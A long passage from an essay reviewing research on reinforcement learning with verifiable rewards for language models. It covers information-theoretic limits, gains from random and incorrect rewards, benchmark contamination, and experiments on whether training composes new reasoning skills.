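One reply to the low-information argument is that a long run can receive a lot of information in total. R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts could have supplied up to one bit each, or about 660 kilobytes altogether. Repeating one problem adds almost nothing once the model has learned the answer, but a long run on many different problems keeps adding new information. The claim that a run receives little information therefore holds for short runs but is much weaker for long ones.

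The essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) argues that bit counts also leave out what the bits are about. Most of the information in text concerns details that don't affect whether a model can solve a given problem, whereas every bit of reward concerns success. Morris and colleagues similarly argue that when a model samples many responses, features that lead to reward are reinforced consistently, while the effects of irrelevant features tend to cancel out. A few relevant bits can therefore change a model's behavior substantially, even if its weights barely change. But the essay acknowledges that reinforcement learning works only when the desired behavior is already close to what the base model does.

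A more serious objection is that a learner can get more out of a signal by computing with it. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero started from random play, knowing only the rules, and reached a superhuman level at chess and Go by playing against itself. The results of ten million chess games, each a win, a loss or a draw, would carry at most 16 million bits, or 2 megabytes. Even those bits would add no information to the rules, which fit on a few pages and determine the result of every possible game. AlphaZero's skill came from computing the consequences of those rules.

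Unlike RLVR, AlphaZero searched through possible continuations before each move, which gave its network something to learn at every position, not just at the end of the game. Systems that learn from scratch also need enormous amounts of practice. According to the essay, agents took millions of hours of play to learn simple Atari games that a person can pick up in minutes. The comparison therefore shows that a skill can require far more computation than information, but not that GRPO can build complex skills efficiently.

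The weakest premise is therefore that a complex new skill needs more information than the rewards supply. A complex skill may be simple to specify for a model that already has its parts. Qu's models could rotate a string and change its first digit, and an instruction to do one and then the other takes only a few bits. So the argument doesn't show whether the base model occasionally sampled a solution or had never put it together.

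The argument is much stronger for short runs on very little data. Sixty steps on the sail problem improved the model's accuracy in geometry and number theory, but four bits about a cube root can't have taught it either subject. The model also had little opportunity to work out new methods by computation during the run, since every rollout addressed a problem it could already nearly solve. The 13-parameter result supports a similar conclusion, because training can't store more than 208 bits in the adapter, however much computation it uses. In both cases, most of what the model needed must already have been in its weights, though not necessarily in a form it could readily sample. The same conclusion doesn't follow for a run as long as R1-Zero's, which trained the whole model on many different problems.

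## Why do random and incorrect rewards sometimes improve a model?

Training on the sail problem gave the model about four bits of information about which answer was correct, while a random reward gives it none. If a model trained on random rewards still improves, it can't have learned the right answers from the reward, so the improvement must depend on its existing weights and the prompts. Researchers can therefore use random rewards to test how much training can elicit from a model without teaching it which answers are correct.

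*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested spurious rewards, which are either uncorrelated or negatively correlated with correctness. The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps and varied only the reward between runs. Before training, the model solved 49.4 percent of MATH-500.

| Reward | What earns it | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Matching the known answer | 29.1 |
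| Majority vote | Matching the base model's most common answer in 64 samples | 27.1 |
| Incorrect answer | Matching a wrong answer that the base model often gives | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Format | Putting any answer in a box | 13.8 |

The gain from rewarding incorrect answers is easier to explain than the gain from random rewards. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong answers are close to the right ones, so rewarding them reinforces reasoning that is mostly sound, as with the slightly wrong answer to the sail problem. A response also earns a reward only if the verifier can extract an answer from it, which favors responses that reach a clear conclusion.

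Random rewards improved accuracy repeatedly, not just in one lucky run. The team gave the reward with probabilities of 0.1, 30, 50 and 70 percent, and accuracy eventually rose by 15 to 20 points each time. With a probability of zero, nothing changed, because every rollout earned the same reward.

Llama and OLMo models gained little from spurious rewards or got worse, and the OLMo models improved substantially only with correct rewards. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did improve with random rewards, but only after about 100 steps.

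The size of the Qwen gain also depends on the starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat its base model when the base model is given worked examples in the prompt, which requires no training. Random rewards don't clearly pass that test. They brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B to about 71 percent on MATH-500, while a single worked example in the prompt brought the same model to 75.4 percent in the one-example experiments.

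### A habit of reasoning in code

Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's unusual habit of writing Python code in its answers. The model could not run the code, so it had to predict the output itself. Before training, it wrote code in 65 percent of its MATH-500 responses, and it was right in 60.9 percent of those responses and 28.0 percent of the others. During training with random rewards, the share of responses with code rose to 95.6 percent.

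The change in this share alone would have raised accuracy to about 59 percent, accounting for roughly half of the observed gain. Some of the rest may come from other habits, such as repeating text less often. On average across the rewards, 58 percent of the improvement came from problems on which the model switched from ordinary language to code.

To test whether code caused the improvement, the team made models begin their responses with "Let's solve this using Python." Without any training, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by 15.0 points but lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's by 21.6 points. The team also tried training with rewards withheld from any response that contained code. Format rewards then no longer helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but incorrect rewards still raised its MATH-500 score by as much as before. Code is therefore an important part of the explanation, but not all of it.

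In contrast, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B used code in 92 percent of its responses, even though it was right more often without code (61.5 percent) than with it (39.9 percent). Almost all of its improvement came from problems on which it stopped using code. Both models improved by using their better method more often, as the selection account predicts. But that account requires a reward that favors the better method, and a random reward doesn't favor either method.

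### How can a coin flip change a model?

Coin-flip rewards penalize correct answers as often as they reward them, on average, so the improvement can't be explained by most of the rewarded answers being correct. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation, so flips of 1, 0, 1 and 0 give advantages of +1, −1, +1 and −1. The opposite flips are equally likely and would push the model in the opposite direction, so the average push over all possible flips is zero.

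A single run still changes the model, because its flips don't cancel exactly. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that updates to a model's parameters that average to zero can also change its average behavior, because probabilities don't change in proportion to the parameters. Suppose a behavior has a probability of 20 percent, and its log-odds are equally likely to rise or fall by 1. The probability becomes either 40 or 8 percent, for an average of 24. A behavior that starts at 80 percent falls to an average of 76. So this effect alone is no reason to expect a common habit, such as reasoning in code, to become more common.

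Shao and colleagues propose that the gains from random rewards depend on clipping, which limits how far GRPO can move the model on one batch of rollouts. GRPO compares each token's current probability with its probability when the model sampled it. With the usual threshold of 0.2, a token in a rewarded rollout gets no further push upward once its probability has risen by more than 20 percent, and a token in a penalized rollout gets no further push downward once its probability has fallen by more than 20 percent.

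With random rewards, the upward and downward pushes cancel on average while a token's probability stays within these limits. Above the upper limit, only the downward pushes remain, and they bring the probability back down. A token with a probability of 0.02 has an upper limit of 0.024, but one with a probability of 0.85 has a limit of 1.02, which it can never reach. Clipping therefore restrains increases in rare tokens but not in common ones, which could gradually concentrate the model on what it already does most often. This would help Qwen2.5-Math, whose most common behavior is also its most accurate, and do little for a model without such a behavior.

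When the team removed clipping in three different ways, accuracy did not robustly improve over 650 steps, though some later runs without clipping did reach high accuracy. Two of the three methods also made only an eighth as many updates, so the model had less opportunity to change. The 2025 version of *Spurious Rewards* left the exact mechanism to future work, while the 2026 conference version presents clipping more firmly as the explanation.

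### Is clipping strong enough?

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argue that clipping does not explain the improvement from random rewards. They repeated the random-reward training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the same main settings and found that clipping affected at most 0.2 percent of tokens. They also calculated that the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

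This calculation is not decisive, because it compares the typical sizes of the two effects without accounting for how they accumulate. Random pushes largely cancel over a run, while a consistent bias adds up. A bias one-seventeenth as large as the random pushes would match their accumulated effect after about 300 updates if it always pointed the same way. The true bias may be much smaller, but the calculation doesn't rule out one that large.

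The training runs are stronger evidence. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping made the model's outputs more predictable and removing it made them less predictable, but accuracy could improve either way. Mao and colleagues also got large gains in some runs of an experiment without clipping. Clipping is therefore not necessary for a run to succeed, though it may affect how often runs do.

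Chen and colleagues suggest that the strength of the model matters more. Suppose c of the G rollouts in a group are correct. They measure the advantage that the correct rollouts should have received but lost because the rewards were random. On average, this loss is

c × (G − c) ÷ G

In a group of 16 rollouts, the loss is 4 when eight are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. The paper concludes that random rewards do less damage to stronger models, and that a smaller part of this damage comes from rewarding wrong answers.

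The formula helps explain why training is steadier in strong models, but not why they improve. It gives the same loss whether two rollouts are correct or 14. In both cases, the loss equals the entire advantage a correct reward would have given, so a random reward preserves none of the useful signal on average.

The evidence that gains extend beyond Qwen2.5-Math is more useful. A Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 improved both with and without clipping. Without clipping, it rose from 65.6 to 76.6 percent on MATH-500 within 100 training steps, before the run became unstable. Part of these gains may come from finishing more responses within the team's limit of 8,192 tokens, an effect Yang measured in another model distilled from R1. QwQ-32B, a stronger reasoning model, improved when the team trained it on past AIME problems, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved little on the same data.

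### Did the model remember the test?

Another explanation is that Qwen had already seen the benchmark. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested for this contamination by giving models the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem. According to the survey *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest of the problem correctly 54.6 percent of the time, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. The exact numbers and wording of an unfinished problem are hard to guess, so this is strong evidence that Qwen's training data included many of these problems.

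*Reasoning or Memorization?* generated new arithmetic problems of adjustable length so that memorization would not help. Correct rewards brought steady gains on these problems, but random and incorrect rewards did not. Mao and colleagues also describe a study by Yan and colleagues (2026), who changed the model's internal activity to look for the source of the benchmark gains. The study found evidence that the model's middle layers retrieve memorized answers.

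Results on newer problems support the same conclusion. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on AIME 2024 by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On AIME 2025, which was held after the model's training data cutoff, correct rewards clearly did better than the others, which changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points. However, even a 4.5-point change is little more than one problem.

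Memorized answers don't explain everything. Shao and colleagues found that the model stayed accurate when the numbers in familiar problems changed, even though a stored answer would then be wrong. When the story around a problem changed, the model stopped using code. This suggests that it learned a method from problems like those in the benchmark and uses it when a problem looks familiar. The new arithmetic problems had neither memorized answers nor the familiar style, so results on them can't show whether random rewards had been bringing out the memorized answers or the learned method.

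If the gains come from remembered answers, they still fit the sharpening view, because random rewards would have made existing information easier to retrieve. But the gains would not be evidence about reasoning. Gupta and Joshi, who surveyed 58 studies of faulty rewards, consider the dispute unresolved.

### Random rewards as a probe

Mao and colleagues use gains from random rewards to measure what a model is ready to learn. They prove that if the rewards are independent of the model's responses, replacing the answer key with any other leaves the distribution of training runs unchanged. Any average gain therefore shows what training can bring out of a model without information about which answers are correct. The paper calls this "reachability".

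They applied the method to OLMo-2-7B, whose developers have released checkpoints from throughout its training. The team generated arithmetic word problems from templates for the task and held out 200 for testing. Each run trained only a small LoRA adapter for 500 steps, with four rollouts of one problem per step. At each checkpoint, the team made four runs with correct rewards and eight with random ones.

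| Checkpoint | Starting accuracy | Mean gain, correct rewards | Mean gain, random rewards | Best random run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 billion tokens into pretraining | 0.5% | 0.4 points | 0.5 points | 2.0% |
| End of pretraining (3.9 trillion tokens) | 2.5% | 79.5 points | 4.3 points | 13.0% |
| 5 billion tokens into mid-training | 13.5% | 85.9 points | 26.8 points | 77.5% |

Mao and colleagues describe three stages. At first, in the dormant stage, neither correct nor random rewards help. Later in pretraining, in the receptive stage, correct rewards become effective while random ones remain weak. In mid-training, in the autodidactic (self-taught) stage, random rewards can also produce large gains. OLMo-3-7B followed a similar order, but the smaller SmolLM2-1.7B did not reach the last stage at any checkpoint tested.

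Accuracy before training did not predict these differences. Two early OLMo-2 pretraining checkpoints both scored 3.5 percent, but training with correct rewards raised the first to an average of 5 percent and the second to 31 percent. This supports Donoway and colleagues' warning about scores from before training.

The last stage is much less stable than its name suggests. Random rewards usually lowered accuracy or made little difference, but occasionally improved it greatly. Across the 12 mid-training checkpoints, the mean change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points, and the mean gain exceeded 10 points at only three. Average accuracy across all 96 mid-training runs rose from 18.5 to 22.2 percent, but 55 runs ended below their starting score.

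OLMo-2's change during mid-training plausibly came from the mid-training data, which included grade-school word problems similar to the ones in the test. The test problems were newly generated, so the model could not have memorized their answers, but it had been trained on problems that require the same kind of reasoning.

### The same rollouts and the same rewards

A later checkpoint could gain more from random rewards just because it learns from better rollouts. Mao and colleagues tested this with the last pretraining checkpoint and the one from 5 billion tokens into mid-training. Each checkpoint generated four responses to each of 500 problems. Each then trained on each set of responses, with the same coin flips and starting adapters. The team repeated the experiment 16 times.

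| Source of rollouts | Checkpoint trained | Starting accuracy | Mean gain | Median final accuracy | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 2.8% | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 11.5% | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 4.5% | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 19.0% | 57.0% |

The best run is a poor guide to the typical effect. When the later checkpoint trained on the earlier one's rollouts, one run reached 80 percent, but the mean gain was 4.5 points and the median run finished below where it started. Without the best run, the mean gain would have been 0.4 points. Adding runs can also raise the maximum but never lower it, so the best result partly reflects how many runs researchers did.

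Picking the best run also brings back information that random rewards remove, because identifying that run requires the answer key. Choosing among 16 runs adds at most four bits of information, but that can be enough to pick a run that scores 80 percent over one that scores 2 percent. The mean score across runs doesn't depend on this choice, and the paper itself defines reachability in terms of expected performance.

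Even the difference in means is uncertain. Only one of the six planned statistical tests remained significant after correction for multiple testing. It showed that the later checkpoint's accuracy changed more than the earlier one's, in either direction, when both checkpoints trained on the earlier one's rollouts. The experiment is good evidence that the model's own state affects its response to training, but weaker evidence that the later checkpoint reliably improves more.

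The scoring rule creates a further difficulty, because these models sometimes invent another problem after answering the first, and the main scorer may then take its answer from the invented one. When the team ignored everything after the start of a new question, the earlier checkpoint's starting accuracy rose from 2.5 to 41.5 percent, while the later one's rose only from 13.5 to 14.5. Under this rule, training made the earlier checkpoint worse and raised the later one to an average of 38 or 39 percent, depending on the rollouts, which is slightly below where the earlier one started. Much of the effect of random rewards may therefore be on how the model presents its answers rather than how well it solves problems.

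The effect also depends on the prompts. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the word problems with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem. Accuracy changed by more than 10 points in 16 of 32 runs with a late mid-training checkpoint. Only four of those 16 runs improved, including one that rose from 20.5 to 68.5 percent, and average accuracy with the instruction fell to 17.5 percent. When the whole prompt was random tokens, no run changed by more than 10 points. The instruction seems to make the model produce mathematical text, and random updates on that text then change how it does math, which can raise or lower its accuracy.

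These results may explain why researchers disagree about whether random rewards work. If one run in eight succeeds, there is a 67 percent chance that all the runs in a three-run study fail, while a study that reports the best of 32 runs will almost certainly report a success. The results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B look more consistent, but that model has an unusually useful behavior for training to amplify.

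### What random rewards show about latent ability

The Qwen result is a clear case of elicitation. The model already reasoned in code in most of its samples, its code was usually right, and adding one sentence to the prompt produced much of the same improvement. This behavior passes the sampling test for latency with only a few samples. The OLMo-2 results are harder to classify because Mao and colleagues did not measure how pass@k changed. They note that a gain from random rewards does not prove that the starting model already had a complete method for solving the problems.

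A model may have an ability even if random rewards do not improve its performance. The OLMo-2 checkpoint from the end of pretraining gained 4.3 points from random rewards and 79.5 from correct ones. The correct rewards came from 2,000 rollouts, so they carried at most 2,000 bits of information. With the stricter cutoff for reading answers, the same checkpoint solved about 40 percent of the problems before reinforcement learning. Much of the ability was present, but the model needed informative rewards to express it reliably. Because elicitation can depend on correct rewards, this result is also relevant to rewards that are partly wrong.

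The gains from random rewards also don't show that correct rewards work in the same way, because the two led to different behavior. When Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with correct rewards, its use of code first rose and then declined as it became more accurate in ordinary language. With random rewards, the model kept using code. The scores on MATH-500 were nevertheless within 8 points of each other.

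Results from Qwen2.5-Math alone can't support a general claim about reinforcement learning, because large gains are unusually easy to get on this model family and almost any reward would look effective. Qwen2.5-Math has a common and accurate habit that training can amplify, it had probably seen many of the test problems, and its default prompt gives it a low starting score. Shao and colleagues tested this concern by applying two published methods, one of which trains on a single example, to models from several families. Both methods consistently improved Qwen models but, with few exceptions, didn't improve the others.

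Much of the evidence for the sharpening view, including most of the pass@k comparisons and the strongest one-example results, comes from Qwen models, which have had extensive mathematical training. The findings may not hold for models that have had less. Shao and colleagues recommend testing new rewards on several model families and comparing them with random rewards. The OLMo-2 results are also a reason to repeat each comparison many times, since a single random-reward run could end anywhere from 0 to 90 percent.

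## When has reinforcement learning produced something the base model could not do?

Much of the evidence for the sharpening view comes from fairly short runs on mathematics, a subject already covered heavily in many base models' training. A harder test is a task that the base model fails no matter how many times researchers sample it. Several teams have found such tasks and used reinforcement learning to train models to solve them. In the best cases, the model learned to combine steps it could already perform into new solutions, but only when earlier training had prepared it in particular ways.

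### Longer training on more varied tasks

In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps. The run was about a fifth as long as R1-Zero's, but over four times as long as the one in which Yue and colleagues saw pass@256 fall. They used about 136,000 training problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following.

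The team also kept a penalty for drifting from a reference model, but periodically reset the reference to a recent copy of the model being trained. According to the formula for the penalized optimum, each reset lets the log-odds of success rise by up to another 1/β. The penalty therefore limits how fast the model changes without tying it permanently to its starting point.

The largest gains were on logic puzzles, where single-attempt accuracy rose by about 55 points. On some types of puzzle, the trained model solved every problem, while the base model failed at every number of attempts the team tested. The trained model could also solve a planning puzzle that was not in its training data and that the base model could not solve. In this puzzle, agents on a grid move boxes to their targets.

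These results contradict the strong form of the sharpening view at the budgets tested, but it is unclear how far they generalize. A model this small lacks many skills that a larger one gets from pretraining, so it has more left to learn. The clearest gains were also on puzzles generated by a program from fixed rules. A base model can fail every attempt at an unfamiliar puzzle because it misunderstands the answer format, so some of the gain may come from learning the format.

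In mathematics, where the starting model was already strong, pass@k at large k sometimes stayed flat or fell. Wu and colleagues found few newly solved problems, and their main comparison used a ProRL model. The starting model's pretraining data is also secret, so outside researchers cannot check whether it had seen similar puzzles.

### Combining functions the model had learned separately

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoided this uncertainty by inventing the skills themselves. They wrote 25 functions that transform strings, for example by reordering or filtering characters, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16.

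The team taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the functions through rejection fine-tuning, which means sampling worked answers from a model and training it on the correct ones. They included each function's definition in the prompt when sampling answers but removed it for training, so that the model had to remember what each name meant.

In the next stage, the model practiced nested problems such as func_2(func_16(x)), which require applying one function and then another. The reward depended only on the final string. The team had the model practice on combinations of one set of functions and tested it on combinations of a separate set. Pretraining could not have taught the model what func_16 does, and the model had never practiced the combinations in the test, so neither memorized answers nor familiar function names can explain an improvement.

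| Training in the second stage | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Below 25% | Near 0% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

Accuracy on combinations of four functions rose from 1 to 15 percent, even though no training problem combined more than two. The skill also transferred to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. A model that already knew the game's individual steps solved 35 percent of three-step problems after practicing combinations only on strings.

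Yuan and colleagues also compared pass@k and found large gains on difficult combinations where the starting model scored near zero. They suggest that earlier comparisons missed such gains because they used benchmarks with many problems the base models could already solve. Solving those problems doesn't require learning a new method.

The experiment rules out prior exposure to these functions, but not to the general idea of combining functions. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, object that a large pretrained model may already have patterns for composing steps, which the training could have amplified. This is plausible because nested function calls are common in code. The model must also have been able to solve some pairs before it practiced them, because rejection fine-tuning on pairs needs correct samples to start from.

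### Training has to reward the combination

The top row of the table shows that practice on separate skills was not enough. *OMEGA* (2025) found the same in mathematics. After reinforcement learning on two separate skills, models often scored above 69 percent on each but almost always failed to generalize to problems that required both. On problems that required a different kind of strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the training in *OMEGA* gave the models no incentive to combine skills.

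*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also reports that training on separate skills may not prepare a model for combined tasks, and that training on combined tasks improves the separate skills too. A model's failure to combine skills it practiced separately is therefore weak evidence about what reinforcement learning could do with better problems.

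The same approach works with ordinary mathematics problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on pairs of problems, joined so that the answer to one became an input to the next, then tested them on chains of three. A 4-billion-parameter model solved 69 percent of the chains, compared with 40 percent after reinforcement learning on the original problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78 and 58 percent. These are average success rates over eight attempts, so they show that the models became more reliable at combining steps, but not that they were unable to combine them before.

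A model that solves longer problems may have learned to continue for longer without learning to combine steps in new ways. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) distinguishes these possibilities by representing each solution to the arithmetic game Countdown as a tree, with a branch for each smaller calculation. After reinforcement learning, models solved problems with more numbers and used tree shapes that had not appeared in training. They learned shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones and remained weak on trees that branch heavily to the right, so the number of steps alone doesn't determine how hard a new combination is to learn.

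### Following a new strategy as it forms

Abdulsalam and colleagues addressed their own objection to the string experiment by pretraining a model from scratch on data they generated. The data used an artificial language with 20 letters and rules for replacing a single letter with a longer string, or a longer string with a single letter. For example, if one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", the string "bae" shrinks to "bc" and then to "a". The pretraining data contained only examples of one rule being applied at a time.

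The team then trained the model with GRPO to reduce long strings to a target letter within 256 tokens. Solutions that applied one rule at a time fit within this limit at level 1 but not at higher levels, where the model needed a shorter method. Training used levels 1 to 3, and the test added levels 4 and 5.

Before this training, the model solved 10 of 16 problems at level 1 with 1,024 attempts at each. It solved three at level 2, one at level 3 and none at levels 4 and 5. After training, it could solve problems at levels 4 and 5 within 16 attempts. Before training, the model failed all 32,768 attempts at the 32 hardest problems, so its average success rate on them is unlikely to have been above about 1 in 11,000.

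The trained model learned to combine rules into single steps, such as turning "bae" directly into "a". These combined steps began to spread after about 5,000 training iterations and outnumbered the original steps by about iteration 12,500. Late in training, most combined steps reused combinations the model had found earlier, so the model was building up a stable set of shortcuts.

The verifier checked only the format and the final letter, so the model could have earned rewards with invalid steps. The team therefore compared every step with the rules. Rejection fine-tuning produced many shortcuts that broke the rules, while GRPO increasingly produced valid shortcuts.

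The difference comes from how the two methods use failures. Suppose that a group contains G rollouts, of which n succeed. A certain kind of step appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures. Ignoring clipping and the penalty, GRPO makes the step more common if

k⁺ ÷ n − k⁻ ÷ (G − n)

is positive and less common if it is negative. If an invalid step appears in two of four successes and three of four failures, the result is 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, so GRPO discourages it. Rejection fine-tuning discards the failures and trains the model to copy the two successes, including the invalid step. This may also help explain why rejection fine-tuning did so poorly in the string experiment.

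The experiment is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can create useful steps that were absent from pretraining. However, the 256-token limit was part of the reason the original model could not solve the hardest problems. It lacked a reliable way to shorten its solutions, but with a higher limit it might have solved some of these problems one rule at a time.

The result also does not meet the strictest test of the strong form, which compares the base model's failures with all the samples drawn during training. The run lasted more than 12,500 iterations, with four rollouts per prompt, so training could have found combinations too rare to appear in 1,024 attempts. Sixty percent of the training problems had solutions that fit within the limit, so the model received rewards while it was still discovering shortcuts.

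### The same test with a pretrained language model

Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, which had to simplify logic circuits. Supervised training taught it what each invented gate symbol meant and how to remove one gate at a time. GRPO then rewarded correct final answers within 128 tokens. Of 160 test circuits that required a shorter route, the trained model solved 57 within 16 attempts. The starting model rarely solved any of them, even with 1,024 attempts.

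Every success used at least one valid combined step, and the model applied these steps correctly when the variable names changed. It also used one simplification that training had neither shown nor required, on seven of the nine circuits where it applied. Like the simplifications the model had practiced, this one removes a part of the circuit that always has the same value. The model did not use a structurally different simplification, replacing "(X and Y) or X" with X, on any of the 11 circuits where it would have worked. The new skill was therefore more general than a list of memorized steps, but it did not extend to every kind of simplification.

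### Applying reinforcement learning during pretraining

Most language models go through supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, which may affect whether reinforcement learning appears to add anything. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* tested this by pretraining a model with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens and applying GRPO to checkpoints along the way. At the checkpoint pretrained on only 4 billion tokens, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2 to about 18 percent and also raised pass@32 substantially.

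The researchers also tried the usual order, supervised fine-tuning on one written solution per problem followed by GRPO. In their main example, fine-tuning raised both pass@1 and pass@32. GRPO then raised pass@1 further but slightly lowered pass@32, which is the sharpening pattern.

However, from about 10 billion tokens onward, direct reinforcement learning and the usual sequence ended with similar scores at both k = 1 and k = 32. Direct reinforcement learning produced the increase in pass@32 that otherwise came from supervised fine-tuning, without needing written solutions. Whether reinforcement learning "expands" or "sharpens" a model's abilities therefore depends partly on which earlier model researchers compare it with. When the team fine-tuned on all the available solutions, about 23 per problem, supervised fine-tuning alone beat direct reinforcement learning at pass@8 and pass@32.

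The early results are also less reliable than the later ones. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs failed to improve, and the main figures omit them. The reward also included credit for formatting, so some of the gain may come from better presentation of answers.

Direct reinforcement learning was less effective on MATH, a harder benchmark. A model with 4 billion parameters gained no more than the smaller model, but adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text to the smaller model's pretraining produced a much larger gain. A checkpoint's pass@k before reinforcement learning also predicted its score afterward. Even where reinforcement learning widened the range of problems a model could solve, the result depended heavily on what the model had learned in pretraining.

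### Adding a few outside solutions

A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem if every rollout fails. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* describes a way to make such problems usable. In each of three rounds, the researchers gave the model 256 attempts at every training problem, then chose ten problems it had solved only after many attempts and ten it had not solved at all. The model trained on a teacher's written solutions to these 20 problems before continuing with GRPO on a wider set.

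The curriculum raised average pass@256 across five models by 9.8 points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Before training, the five models had left a combined 538 test problems unsolved after 256 attempts at each. After training with the curriculum, they solved 226 of these but failed 38 problems that they had previously solved.

This is good evidence that combining training methods can extend what a model solves within 256 attempts, but not that reinforcement learning alone can. The teacher's solutions may have supplied methods the model lacked. The starting scores were also surprisingly low. An 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved only 15 percent of MATH-500 in single attempts, whereas a Llama model distilled from R1 started at 66 percent in the random-reward experiments. Some of the gain may therefore come from the model learning to finish its responses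 or present its answers correctly.

### What must the model know first?

Two models of similar size can respond very differently to the same training. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B to play Countdown for 250 steps. Both started with low scores, but Qwen reached about 60 percent and Llama only about 30 percent.

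The team looked for behaviors that might explain the difference. Even before reinforcement learning, Qwen was more likely than Llama to check its results (verification), abandon an approach that wasn't working (backtracking), set intermediate goals, and work backward from the target. Llama rarely did these things, and reinforcement learning did little to change that.

To test whether the habits mattered, the researchers first fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions, written by another language model, that displayed them. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. Fine-tuning on solutions with the right habits but wrong answers worked equally well, so Llama had needed a way to search for answers more than examples of correct ones. Replacing the reasoning with placeholder text of the same length did not help, and Llama scored only about 30 to 35 percent.

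Llama also caught up when the habits came from mathematical web text instead of Countdown examples. The team selected and processed this text to emphasize the habits, then continued Llama's pretraining on it. These results support the sharpening view for these habits, because reinforcement learning mostly strengthened what another stage had supplied. But 250 steps is a short run, so the results don't show that Llama could never have developed the habits through rewards alone.

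In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) found a similar dependence on complete methods of solving a problem. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to do arithmetic with unfamiliar symbols. In some problems, the model had to find the result of applying several operations to a given starting value. In others, it was given the result and had to find the starting value. A model can solve either kind by working forward or backward, but each kind has a more natural direction.

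Models that had learned only forward or only backward reasoning did not learn the other direction during reinforcement learning. They improved on the problems that suited the direction they knew and hardly at all on the others, so their overall accuracy leveled off at about 60 percent for forward reasoning and 50 percent for backward reasoning. A model that had already learned both directions reached at least 95 percent on both kinds of problem, mainly by learning which direction to use.

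This conflicts with the results from the artificial language, where new steps did appear. The length of training may explain part of the difference. Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained for 500 to 1,000 steps with a fairly strong penalty for changing the model, while the combined steps in the artificial language began to spread only after about 5,000 training steps. The tasks also differ, and a model may more easily learn to join two familiar steps than discover an entirely different method, especially if the old method still earns some reward.

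Even to learn combinations, the model in one study needed experience of carrying out the steps in sequence as well as knowledge of each one. Abdulsalam and colleagues varied how often their pretraining data contained several string-shortening steps in a row. When such sequences were rare, reinforcement learning never reliably produced combined steps. A control also did poorly when its data had about as many shortening steps in total as a more successful version, but fewer of them in a row.

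In Qu's string experiment, which adapts the setup of Yuan and colleagues, two models that had mastered both operations gained nothing from GRPO until 100 worked examples enabled them to produce some complete solutions. GRPO then raised pass@64 for one of the models, Qwen3-1.7B, from 18 to 48 percent, so it also helped with problems that the model had been unable to solve within 64 attempts.

Qu also tested models that had learned only one of the operations. After training on 100 worked examples of combinations, GRPO still did not help. After 300, the models succeeded in 0.1 to 0.5 percent of attempts, and GRPO raised this to between 17 and 40 percent. These models still almost always failed at the second operation by itself, apparently because they had learned it only as part of a longer solution. In this experiment, the best sign that reinforcement learning would work was an occasional complete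 success, not a high score on each separate skill.

These results are compatible with those of Yuan and colleagues. Their model could already combine some pairs of functions when reinforcement learning began, so it had successes to learn from. It then extended what it learned to longer combinations that it had rarely or never solved.

### Does a new combination count as a new behavior?

The answer depends on which of the three tests for latent behavior one uses.

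| Behavior | Nonzero probability | Appears within a stated number of samples | Parts present, and modest training combines them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of string functions (Yuan and colleagues) | Latent | Latent for some pairs, since the model sampled correct answers | Latent |
| Hardest problems in the artificial language (Abdulsalam and colleagues) | Latent | New at 1,024 samples | Latent only if thousands of training steps count as modest |
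| Two operations in Qu's two Qwen models | Latent | New at 64 samples | Latent only if 100 worked examples count as modest |

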